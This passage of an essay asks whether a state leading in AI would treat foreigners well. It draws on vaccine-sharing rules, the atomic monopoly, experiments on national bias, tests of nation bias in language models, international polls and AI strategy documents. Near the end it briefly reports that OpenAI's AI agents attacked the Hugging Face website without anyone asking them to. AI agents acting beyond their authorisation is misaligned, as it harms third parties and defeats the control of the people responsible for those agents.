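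The priority is for residents rather than nationals. Cécile Fabre, one of the philosophers behind the proposal, said in Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021) that people who live together under the same state's authority can have obligations to each other that they don't have to a Kenyan in Kenya. A Kenyan nurse living in London would therefore have the same claim to a British dose as her British neighbours.

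Emanuel and colleagues reject four excuses for keeping more vaccine: that a country developed it, that its taxpayers funded it, that it wants to end the pandemic's economic and social burdens, and that its other measures against Covid have failed. Accepting the last excuse would reward bad government, because a country that mishandled the epidemic could claim more of the world's vaccines.

The rule limits national priority without giving everyone equal weight. Until deaths at home fall to flu levels, a government may use a dose to prevent one death among its residents when the same dose would prevent two abroad. A lower threshold for sharing would reduce that loss of life. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Vaccine Nationalism: Striking the Balance* (2021) describes a proposal to let countries keep doses only until they have vaccinated health workers, the elderly and other vulnerable people. In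 Moore and colleagues' model, sharing did the most good if countries began at once or after vaccinating everyone aged 65 and over. Waiting until everyone over 40 had two doses did much less good, because by then the virus had already spread through many poor countries.

### Whether AI could have a threshold

A threshold for AI is easiest to imagine in defence. Suppose a state has an AI that finds dangerous flaws in software. It could first use the system to protect its own hospitals and power grid, until the harm from cyberattacks fell to what people put up with in an ordinary bad year. Under the rule, it would then have to help other countries protect theirs. This would work much as it does for vaccines, but it would need better statistics on cyberattacks than governments now have.

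The flu standard could also apply, almost unchanged, to AI's medical benefits. If an AI-designed drug were scarce, a government could supply its own residents until the disease stopped being an emergency. The excuses that Emanuel and colleagues reject would come up again, because American companies and taxpayers will say they paid for the technology. The reply to that claim is at least as strong for AI, since companies train their models on writing from all over the world and run them on chips made largely in Taiwan.

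A threshold doesn't work if it is defined as a lead over a rival. Vaccinating Kenyans doesn't reduce the protection of vaccinated Britons, but a state's military safety depends partly on what its rivals can do. Suppose that the United States and China each felt safe only with a six-month lead. They could never both feel safe, because only one can be ahead. A rule that let each keep its AI to itself until it felt safe would allow both to race forever. The threshold would have to be something both could reach at once, such as confidence that neither could disable the other's nuclear forces. Inspectors might be able to check that, but they couldn't check whether a country feels safe.

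Advanced AI also has no accepted background risk. People have lived with flu for centuries and know roughly how many it kills, but no one has comparable figures for losing control of an AI system, so a government could set the limit wherever it suited its current plans.

### How far each case resembles AI

| | Atomic bomb | Covid-19 vaccines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held it | One government | Companies selling mostly to rich states | Companies, mostly American |
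| Length of the lead | Four years | About a year before supplies became plentiful | Six to nine months over China |
| Copying | Slow, and needs large plants | Needs specialised factories | Quick once someone has the trained model |
| Effect of sharing on the owner | Arms a rival | Delays some protection at home, but slows the virus | Depends on the system |
| Danger of losing control of it | Accidents and theft | Very small | Possibly catastrophic |

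The atomic monopoly is a better guide than the vaccines to the politics of controlling AI. Officials who think a lead will soon disappear face the same pressure to use it that Russell described, and any agreement has to settle who gives up what first. But the Acheson-Lilienthal plan depended on uranium plants being hard to hide. An authority could likewise own or monitor the largest AI data centres, but it couldn't easily find every copy of a leaked model. If AI speeds up its own development, an AI lead might also grow in a way that the American monopoly never did.

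The vaccine case is the better guide to how leaders treat people who pose no threat to them. Sharing AI could require giving up much less than sharing vaccines did in 2021, because a company that gives away a model still has it. But rich countries had a selfish reason to share vaccines, since infections abroad could produce new variants, and they may have no such reason to share AI.

In 1946 the United States offered to put the bomb under international control, though only on its own terms. In 2020 it refused to join COVAX, but it joined under a new president and eventually donated more than 600 million doses. So a state may choose not to rule foreigners and still make them wait for help. Foreigners deciding whether to trust a state that leads in AI have reason to ask it to commit both to not ruling them and to helping them promptly.

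## Psychological experiments: how people judge their own nation's goodness

The benevolent-power argument requires someone to judge which state would treat the world best, and that person is usually a citizen or official of one of the candidates. No experiment has tested the officials who run AI programmes, but psychologists have asked thousands of other people, many of them students, how important their own country is, how right its actions were, and how virtuous they themselves are.

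### Shares of history that add up to more than 100%

For *We Made History* (2018), Zaromb, Liu and colleagues asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what share of world history their country had contributed, from 0 to 100%. Swiss students gave the lowest average, 11%, and Russians the highest, 61%. Americans gave 30% and Malaysians 39%. Warren (2020) reports the British average as 55% in *Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in?* The 35 averages add up to 1,156%, and the survey left out about 160 countries.

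Some of this excess may have nothing to do with pride, because people overestimate small percentages of many kinds. *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys* (erikgahner.dk) applies this explanation to the study. Someone who has no idea how to measure a share of world history may pick a number near the middle of the scale.

A later survey, *Competing national memories of World War II* (Roediger, Abel and colleagues, 2019), makes it possible to separate the two effects. It covered 1,338 people from eight Allied and three Axis countries. People from the Allied countries first said how responsible their own country was for the victory, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the eight Allies and "other countries". Each Ally was also rated by people from the other ten countries.

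| Country | Own estimate, asked alone | Own estimate, in a list of Allies | Estimate by people from the other ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (for the Soviet Union) | 75% | 64% | 20% |
| United States | 54% | 37% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 51% | 29% | 19% |
| China | 37% | 17% | 3% |

Across the eight Allies, the first answers added up to 309% and the second to 191%, so listing the other countries removed a good part of the exaggeration. But people filling in the same list still gave their own country far more than outsiders did, which a general difficulty with percentages can't explain. People in the defeated countries exaggerated too. Germans, Japanese and Italians together claimed 140% of the Axis war effort, and 137% when the researchers repeated the survey in the respondents' own languages.

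Knowing more history doesn't seem to stop people from overestimating their own group's contribution. Russians did better than people from most other countries on a test of facts about the war, and they claimed the most credit. In *Collective Narcissism* (2018), psychologists asked Americans how much of their country's history was due to their home state. Answering questions about American history first did not lower the estimates, which summed to 907% across the 50 states. One likely reason is that people judge a contribution by how easily examples come to mind, and history lessons in their own state or country give them more examples from there.

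These surveys measure how important people think their country has been, which is different from how good they think it has been. A student could believe that her country shaped world history mainly by conquering other people. The surveys do show that citizens overrate their side's part in events, and a government that did the same might credit itself with a peace that its rivals helped to keep.

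### The same act by one's own side and by a rival

Moral judgments of states are harder to test because states seldom do exactly the same thing. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp avoided this problem by giving American university students statements that could be true of either superpower, describing similar or identical acts, and changing which country they were about. In results published in 1965, the students judged the acts more favorably when they were attributed to the United States than when they were attributed to the Soviet Union.

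Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, had 320 first-year students rate 50 identical American and Soviet acts. They used factor analysis to find groups of answers that rise and fall together. Warlike or hostile acts formed the largest group for both countries, but the three smaller groups had little in common between the two countries. The students apparently interpreted some of the same acts differently depending on which country had done them.

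Decades later, *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* repeated the exercise with some of the original statements and some new ones, and added French-Canadian students. Both groups showed a double standard. Canada was not a superpower, but it was America's neighbour and ally, so the result suggests that a government can't rely on its allies for a neutral opinion of itself.

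A defender of the students can argue that the acts were identical only as described. A missile base near a rival's border may be more alarming if its owner has recently invaded its neighbours. The experiments cannot show how much of the double standard was prejudice rather than a reasonable guess about intentions.

Proposals are easier to compare, because the same text can be attributed to either side. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israelis had written. Participants rated it lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side. Arabs and Jewish "hawks" also thought that a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively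 bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not.

Psychologists call this reactive devaluation. In talks about AI, American officials may think less of a Chinese draft on testing models than they would if their own side had written it, and Chinese officials may do the same with an American draft. Each side could then cite the other's refusal of a fair offer as evidence of bad faith. The dovish participants' responses give some reason for hope, because they suggest that the size of the effect depends on how hostile people already are.

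### Virtuous individuals and proud nations

Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay studied how people rate their own morality in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2016). According to Jacobs, in *We Are Absurdly Confident of Our Superiority*, they recruited 270 adults online and gave them a list of 30 traits covering morality, sociability and competence. Participants rated how well each trait described themselves and the average person.

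Rating oneself above average can be rational. A woman who knows that she returns lost wallets may sensibly give strangers an average score because she knows little about them. Tappin and McKay estimated how much of the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others such reasoning could justify, and counted the rest as irrational. Almost everyone irrationally inflated their own moral qualities, more than their other good traits. This inflation was unrelated to self-esteem, so a government could not avoid it by choosing humble officials.

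These findings concern individuals. Medical Xpress' *Who is the fairest of them all?* (2016) reported that the researchers were still investigating whether groups have the same illusion. People may not judge "we are good" exactly as they judge "I am good", though a leader who thinks of the state as an extension of himself may be making both judgments.

Collective narcissism is the belief that one's group is great and that others fail to appreciate it. Gronfeldt, Cislak and colleagues (2022) measured it during the Covid-19 pandemic in *A Small Price to Pay*. Britons who scored higher were more opposed to cooperating with the European Union on medical equipment, and Americans who scored higher were more willing to release an untested vaccine to beat other countries. Concern for the country's reputation statistically explained both links.

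The vaccine result is the closest this research comes to a race for AI, because it sets safety at home against being first. But it is a correlation, and some other trait might explain both attitudes. The measure also has a problem as evidence against the benevolent-power argument. The usual scale includes the statement, quoted in *The Relationship between the Brexit Vote and Individual Predictors of Prejudice*, that the world would be a much better place if the respondent's national group had a major say in it. Anyone who accepts the argument on behalf of her own country has to agree with this statement, which raises her score whether she reached that view from vanity or from reading history.

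### Language models are not neutral referees

Recent tests give little support to the idea that AI systems are free of national bias, an assumption a government might make when asking one to check its judgment.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven freely downloadable models on 61 imaginary scenarios of war crimes, aggression and similar offences. Each model saw every scenario twice, with only the aggressor and victim swapped. An AI judge scored how differently the model treated the two versions, on a scale from 0 to 15. All seven were less even-handed about real rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine, than about invented or uncontested countries. The gap ranged from 0.5 points for Google's Gemma to 2.1 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Both Qwen models were especially uneven in cases involving China, partly because they sometimes rejected a scenario as false for one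 country and accepted it for the other. The scores measure the size of the difference in treatment, but not which country it favoured.

Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, tested four models, one of them Chinese, on 722 UN Security Council records. Compared with baselines derived partly from countries' actual votes, the models leaned against China and Russia and towards the United States, Britain and France. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) likewise found that Chinese and American models did not differ in how highly they tended to rate care for others, so a model's home country is an unreliable guide to its opinions.

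Models' answers also depend on the language of the question. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions in twelve languages and collected 75,896 answers. The models named Alexander Popov as an inventor of radio 85% of the time in Russian and about half the time in other languages. Asking in a claimant's national language raised the odds that the models named him by 80%, after controlling for the length of the answers and the claimants' fame. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) found that models also tended to score a country higher when the question was in that country's language. Officials in Washington and Beijing who consulted the same model, each in their own language, could therefore both get answers that favour their own country.

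### What a government's confidence is worth as evidence

If a government sincerely believes that its country would be the better leader in AI, how much should an impartial observer learn from that belief? An example with invented numbers gives a rough answer.

Start with an even chance that the country really is the better one. Suppose people call their own nation the better one 95% of the time when it is, and 80% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are right, given that they say so, is

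(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 54%

The belief moves the observer by only four percentage points because people would probably have held it either way. The size of the shift depends on the ratio of the two rates, 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.19. If a neutral judge favored a country 70% of the time when it was better and 30% of the time when it was worse, her verdict in its favor would move an even chance to 70%. It would be far more informative than the patriots' belief, even though she would miss the truth more often than they do when their country is better.

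People's criticism of their own nation is stronger evidence than their praise. In the same example, people deny that their nation is the better one 5% of the time when it is and 20% of the time when it isn't, so a denial lowers the chance that it is better from 50% to 20%. An American who argues that America would make a poor hegemon gives an outsider stronger evidence than one who argues the opposite, though a few people in every country criticise it because they enjoy disagreeing with those around them.

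Having many Americans agree that their country is better adds little evidence. If ten citizens had formed their views independently, their agreement would raise the chance that they are right to about 85%. But citizens go to the same schools and read the same newspapers, so 340 million of them may provide only as much evidence as a few independent witnesses. If Chinese citizens are equally sure of China and equally biased, the two sets of testimony cancel out and the chance returns to 50%.

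A state's confidence that it is the better power has a large effect on how much risk it may accept. In the earlier long-run example, where the risk of extinction was 10% without racing, a state certain of being the better power could race at a risk of up to 22%. A state that was only 54% likely to be the better one could accept about 11%, which is about one percentage point of added risk instead of 12.

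Nobody has measured the two rates, because that would require cases where the right answer was known. If people believed their own country was better in only 40% of the cases where it was worse, their belief would raise the chance that they were right to 70%.

### When each government decides alone

Even unbiased governments can go wrong by acting on their own judgment. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that any one of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, cooling the climate for everyone.

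All twenty nations may have wanted the best for humanity. Each made an estimate that contained some error, and the most optimistic nation acted. This is the unilateralist's curse, which resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the lot is worth.

If each actor has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and *N* actors decide separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

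*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose that a project's true value is −1 and that actors' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would then wrongly judge the value to be positive 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. If national bias also led each of the five to overrate its own project by half a standard deviation, the chance would rise from 58% to 84%.

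The model fits a single irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous AI model for anyone to copy, better than it fits a long race. It also assumes that the project is worth the same whoever carries it out, but a careful laboratory's system might be safer than a careless one's. A government can use that exception to excuse itself, and the surveys suggest that everyone will find this kind of excuse convincing.

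Vetoes produce the opposite mistake. When every member must agree, the most pessimistic one can block a good plan, as any permanent member of the Security Council can. In the joint AGI project that Forethought outlined, the United States would have enough votes to stop a release that every other founder thought safe.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors share their evidence, discount their own optimism, or defer to a group decision. In a version of their model where projects are as likely to be good as bad, the discount is large enough that each of four actors should go ahead only if its own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. They see a case for including everyone the project would affect in any group vote. They also point out that a vote among capable actors leaves out those who could have built the technology but decided it was a bad idea. In AI, such a vote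 would exclude the countries that had shown restraint.

They concede that history may not favour their advice. Much progress came from people who defied the majority, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply mainly on that concession. But people may remember successful rebels better than those whose defiance turned out badly, such as the grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. A mistaken leak also wouldn't put eight billion people at risk, as a mistake with transformative AI might.

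### Biased judges can be right

A biased judgment is weak evidence, but it can still be true. An American in 1942 who thought the United States was better than Nazi Germany was certainly right, though probably also biased. Some regimes are much worse than others, so anyone who concluded from these experiments that every government is equally good would be mistaken.

In a study by Roediger and colleagues, Russians claimed 64% of the credit for the Allied victory in World War II, while people from other countries gave them 20%. The Soviet Union lost more than eight million soldiers, about twenty times as many as the United States, and many historians consider its war effort the most important factor in Germany's defeat. Deaths are a crude measure of contribution, and American supplies helped the Soviet army. Still, the outsiders' 20% may have been further from the truth than the Russians' 64%.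 The researchers suspect that American films and novels shaped the outsiders' answers.

Distrust of a rival's proposal can be reasonable too. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) notes that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an adversary's support for it is useful information. If a Chinese official is eager for a limit on data centres, an American may reasonably wonder whether he knows that China could hide its own.

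A defender of American leadership therefore shouldn't rest the case on how sure Americans feel. She can instead cite facts, such as the camps in Xinjiang or Americans' ability to vote out a president, that could move an impartial observer far above 54%. Her choice of facts can still be biased, because the same observer would also want to hear about Iraq.

### Ways to correct for bias

The simplest correction is to make people think about other countries' contributions. Listing the other Allies cut the average share people claimed for their own country from 40% to 25%. A government could likewise be required to set out what rival states, international bodies and smaller countries contribute to AI safety before it described its own role. This takes almost no effort, but it leaves much of the exaggeration in place.

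Foreign opinion of the leading states deserves attention because outsiders have no motive to flatter themselves. But they can misjudge for other reasons. Outsiders gave China 3% of the credit for winning the Second World War, although it lost perhaps three million soldiers, and they may have known little about that front. Judges should come from countries allied to neither side and should see the evidence before they answer.

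Blinded comparison hides the country's name. Abboud and colleagues checked their AI judge by masking the names in the answers it scored. The scores barely changed, which is good evidence that they did not depend much on the names. People could compare states' conduct in the same way, but only up to a point. Readers would recognize a state described as having invaded Iraq in 2003, and removing every telling detail would remove most of the evidence.

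The source of a draft agreement is easier to hide. A mediator could show American and Chinese negotiators a plan for inspecting data centres and ask for their comments before telling them who wrote it. If one side liked the plan until it learned who the author was, both would know that it objected to the author rather than the terms.

The last test is to ask what a rival's citizen would accept. An American official can take the terms he wants to offer China, swap the two countries' names, and ask whether he would sign. Bernard Baruch's plan of 1946 would have had trouble passing, because few Americans would have opened their laboratories to inspectors while only the Soviet Union had atomic weapons. The citizen in the test should be an ordinary person who wants her family to be safe and doesn't want to rule anybody, since terms that only a dictator would refuse may be fair. If she would refuse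 too, the offer may be unfair in a way the official missed because of his confidence in his own country.

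## Surveys and observation: what the leading states offer others, and what others want

Pollsters have asked tens of thousands of people outside the United States and China what they think of the two countries, both of which are trying to win over those people's governments with offers of AI.

### Trust in a state's AI rules

In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Between 8 January and 26 April, 28,333 people outside the United States answered "a lot", "some", "not too much" or "no trust", according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that in the median country, 53% had at least some trust in the European Union, 37% in the United States and 27% in China. *Trust in own country to regulate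 use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that trust in people's own government was slightly higher, at 55%.

Trust varied widely around these medians. At least 60% of people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, but most European publics did not. Only 7% of Japanese people trusted China. In Kenya and Nigeria, more people trusted than distrusted each country, so a public can trust one without distrusting the other.

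People's trust in a country to regulate AI also depended heavily on their general opinion of that country. In Turkey, 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those who didn't. For China the figures were 55% and 21%. Few people anywhere know much about American or Chinese AI law, so many probably answered based on whether they liked the country.

### Which power foreigners prefer

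Opinions of the two countries have changed a great deal since then. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. It gives yearly medians for 20 of those countries.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of the United States | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
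| Favourable view of China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| Confidence in the American president | 54% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Confidence in Xi Jinping | 19% | 19% | 25% | 31% |

America's ten-point advantage on AI rules may therefore have disappeared. If everyone's trust depended on liking as strongly as it did in Turkey, the changes since 2025 would leave about 32% trusting the United States and 30% trusting China. This is a rough guess, and Turkey may be an extreme case, but the 2025 figures are too old to show that the world prefers American rules.

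In 2026 more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States in 25 of the 36 countries, and the reverse was true in only six. On a simple average of the 36, China leads by about 12 percentage points. An impartialist would weight each country by its population, which cuts the lead to about four points. This is mainly because the United States leads by 22 points in India, which has more than a third of the people in these countries. Without India, China's weighted lead would be about 19 points. The survey also left out people in China.

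Many people had a less favourable view of whichever power, China or the United States, was closer to them. Canadians and Mexicans liked China better, while Indians, Japanese, South Koreans and Filipinos liked the United States better. Pakistan, which borders China, is an exception, with 90% of its people viewing China favourably and 15% the United States. A country with a decisive advantage in AI could coerce people anywhere, so goodwill towards a distant power now may be a poor guide to how people would feel about it then.

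Interviewers in 17 middle-income countries asked the questions closest to benevolence, which were about foreign policy. In the median country, 57% said China takes the interests of countries like theirs into account, and 42% said so of the United States. Three quarters thought the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 45% for China. Yet across all 36 countries, 39% said the American government respects its own citizens' freedoms, and 26% said so of the Chinese government. Many foreigners seem to judge how a state governs at home separately from how it behaves abroad, as Robert Wright did when he counted illegal attacks.

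The Democracy Perception Index, a yearly survey by the polling firm Nira Data, also ranks China above the United States. It scores countries from −100% to +100%. Cyprus Mail (2026) reports the latest scores, based on a survey of 46,600 people in 85 countries, and ScienceBlog reports the previous year's.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +22% | −5% | −16% |
| China | not given | +14% | +7% |
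| Russia | not given | −9% | −11% |

China's score halved in a year, so this survey gives little evidence that global opinion of China is improving. The United States fell below Russia, which was still occupying part of Ukraine, so the ranking probably doesn't reflect a careful judgment about which country would be safer as the dominant world power.

Recent events are a more likely explanation. Nira Data did its interviews between 19 March and 21 April, and in April President Trump said he had considered leaving NATO because European countries wouldn't send ships to the Strait of Hormuz. The other survey's interviews overlapped with the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran, as Michigan Public (2026) points out. Pew Research Center (2026) attributes China's new advantage partly to its improving image but especially to worsening opinions of the United States. A different president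 might reverse much of the change. An impartialist choosing which country should lead for decades should still take the swing seriously, because it suggests how much foreigners' experience of American power depends on elections in which they can't vote.

### Trusting a state and wanting it to lead

None of these polls asked foreigners whether they wanted the United States or China to lead in AI, and trusting a country's rules is different from wanting it to lead. A Kenyan may believe that Washington can make American companies test their products but not want it to decide how Kenya uses AI. Someone else may think a country's rules are weak but want it to lead anyway because they fear its rival.

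A poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a London consultancy, is more relevant because it asked about the AI systems themselves. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that people trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese models, then American ones, while China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. More than three quarters said it was important to keep their data inside their own country.

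In both polls, people put their own country first and the EU or Japan second, and neither of those has an AI lab nearly as advanced as the leading American ones. That fits better with a wish for shared control than with a wish for a benevolent hegemon. But this is weak evidence, because people tend to overrate their own nation, and it is easy to trust Japanese software when Japan isn't in a position to dominate anyone.

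People's use of AI also differs from what they say about it. Most of those who said they distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They may find these tools useful enough to accept a small risk to their privacy, and people can buy a country's products without wanting it to govern them.

Public opinion is least reliable on facts about the competition. The Next Web reports that a "clear majority" in 11 of the 15 countries believed China was ahead. Futurism reports that in Canada 40% chose China and 27% the United States, and in Mexico 49% and 36%, so in at least those two countries China was the most common answer but fell short of a majority. The belief that China is ahead is probably wrong, since the better estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind.

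Americans make the same mistake. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was. The survey also asked how important it was that the United States lead the world in AI. It was extremely or very important to 43%, somewhat important to 34%, and of little or no importance to 22%. Only 26% of people under 30 called it extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. Officials who pursue supremacy in the public's name therefore put more weight on it than much of the public does, especially younger people, who will live longest with the result. About half of respondents (51%) also expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while 7% expected it to narrow.

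### What China offers

China's most substantial offer to other countries is the open-weight models its companies publish, which anyone can download. Over the previous year, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and developers had built more than 151,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen family. Elijah Mwangi, a scholar in Nairobi who favours China's approach, cites these figures in an article on the news site allAfrica. They don't measure how many people the models have helped.

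China's main offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia and Belarus, and says that ten of the founders are African and twelve Asian. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Their signatures bring the total to at least 34.

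According to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), WAICO aims to widen access to AI technology and services and to promote safe and ethical AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent body that follows the UN Charter. Neither mentions any power to inspect a laboratory, stop a dangerous project or punish a member. WAICO therefore looks much weaker than the atomic authority the United States proposed in 1946, and nothing in its announced aims would restrain China, its most powerful member.

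At the conference that followed the signing, Xi promised 5,000 training and seminar places for people from developing countries over five years, or about eight per country per year if shared equally among 130 countries. He also promised centres for applying AI, to be run with the African Union and other regional bodies, and in September he proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large developing economies. Even if China keeps all these promises, the training will be worth far less to most countries than the free models. The pledges are only months old, so it is too early to judge whether China will keep them.

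The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* describes Beijing as also seeking an equal role in setting AI standards. Giving China a role equal to America's would not give one to Kenya or Laos, however, and WAICO is based in Shanghai.

### What the United States offers

The United States offers better technology on stricter conditions. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications, with help from government lending agencies. Buyers of such a package, which officials call the "AI stack", don't have to assemble a working system themselves, but they depend on American suppliers for every part of it.

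Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, supported this policy in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In Chhabra (2025), *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he argued that the country whose AI infrastructure spreads most widely will greatly influence whether AI advances democratic or authoritarian values. He also accused China of trying to make the rest of the world dependent on its products. The accusation may be right, but a programme to have other countries run American models on American chips in American data centres would make them dependent too.

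Chhabra wanted tight limits on chips for China, which he called the most significant factor the United States could control. He said Anthropic had barred users in China and, from September 2025, companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. He also said AI companies have a duty "to put America's national security first". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies, since it competes with Chinese companies.

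American chip policy has also changed direction repeatedly. Chhabra praised the administration for refusing to sell China its Blackwell generation and asked it to hold back the H200 too. Washington lifted the H200 ban anyway, then tightened its rules again in November 2026. It also relaxed chip restrictions on the United Arab Emirates after that country's support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline carried with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Emirates is one of the world's richest countries. If loyalty decides who gets chips, the chips won't go first to the places where welfare economics suggests they would do the most good.

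### What other governments say

Most governments have avoided choosing between the United States and China. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI skills. More than 120 states co-sponsored the first and more than 140 the second, and both passed without a vote. Such support is easy to give, so it shows only that few countries wanted to offend either power. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue in which every member state can take part. These let small countries be heard but give them no authority over the companies that build AI.

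Mwangi wants Africa to have computing capacity, skills and research partnerships so that it doesn't merely consume AI from elsewhere, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate. He speaks for himself, but many Kenyans would probably agree about not taking sides, since in the polls 76% viewed China favourably and 63% the United States. Aditya Vashistha complains that the rest of the world has little say, which is a reason for such countries to deal with both powers, because a government with two possible suppliers can bargain.

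### How far to rely on opinions and offers

Foreign opinion can cast doubt on a country's claim to be benevolent. If an American official says the world would welcome American leadership, the 42% figure for taking other countries' interests into account is evidence against that claim. A Chinese official could quote a better figure, but would also have to explain why so few people in neighbouring Japan and India like China.

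Propaganda complicates both cases. Democracy Without Borders warns that, where governments restrict the media, people may rate their own democracy favourably because of what the state tells them. The same could be true of their views of foreign powers. Public approval also doesn't show how much a country has helped people. South Africa was among the largest recipients of American HIV treatment, yet 35% of its people viewed the United States favourably, compared with 63% in Kenya, another large recipient. South Africans have reasons for their disapproval, including Washington's decision in 2025 to cut off most of its aid. But a utilitarian would still count the lives saved, regardless of what the survivors think of the United States.

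The case for a benevolent hegemon depends partly on how much worse off foreigners would feel under a government they can't vote out. Foreigners are the best available source on this, and a survey could ask them, for instance, how much extra income would persuade them to accept such a government.

Offers are weaker evidence of benevolence than they seem, because a selfish state competing for friends would make them too, as both superpowers did during the Cold War. A country that won the AI race outright would have less reason to be generous, and could withdraw some benefits more easily than others.

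| What a country receives now | What the giver could withdraw |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Later versions, but not copies people already have |
| Training places | Places not yet filled, but not the skills people have learned |
| Chips on the country's own soil | New chips and support |
| Models running on a foreign company's computers | Everything, at once |

A government that doubts either power's long-term goodwill should therefore value the first two rows more than their price suggests. It could also ask for them now, while both powers still want its business. However, old copies lose value as newer models appear, and they would offer little protection against a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

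## Strategy documents: the case that democracies must win, and impartialist replies

The best-known plan for democracies to lead in AI comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who called it an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep the best hardware from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei hoped that even the adversaries would eventually do better by accepting this bargain than by competing.

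Four months earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a starker case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI able to do any remote job by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. He argued that the first state to have superhuman AI would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. He compared the advantage from a lead of one to three years to that of the better-equipped coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which destroyed much of Iraq's army and lost fewer than 400 soldiers.

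The US government published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours).

Four more texts followed in 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* argued that democracies must outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contrasts a future in which democracies have a commanding lead with one in which China is about even with them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out rules for the coalition. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow down, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the website Hugging Face without anyone asking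 them to.

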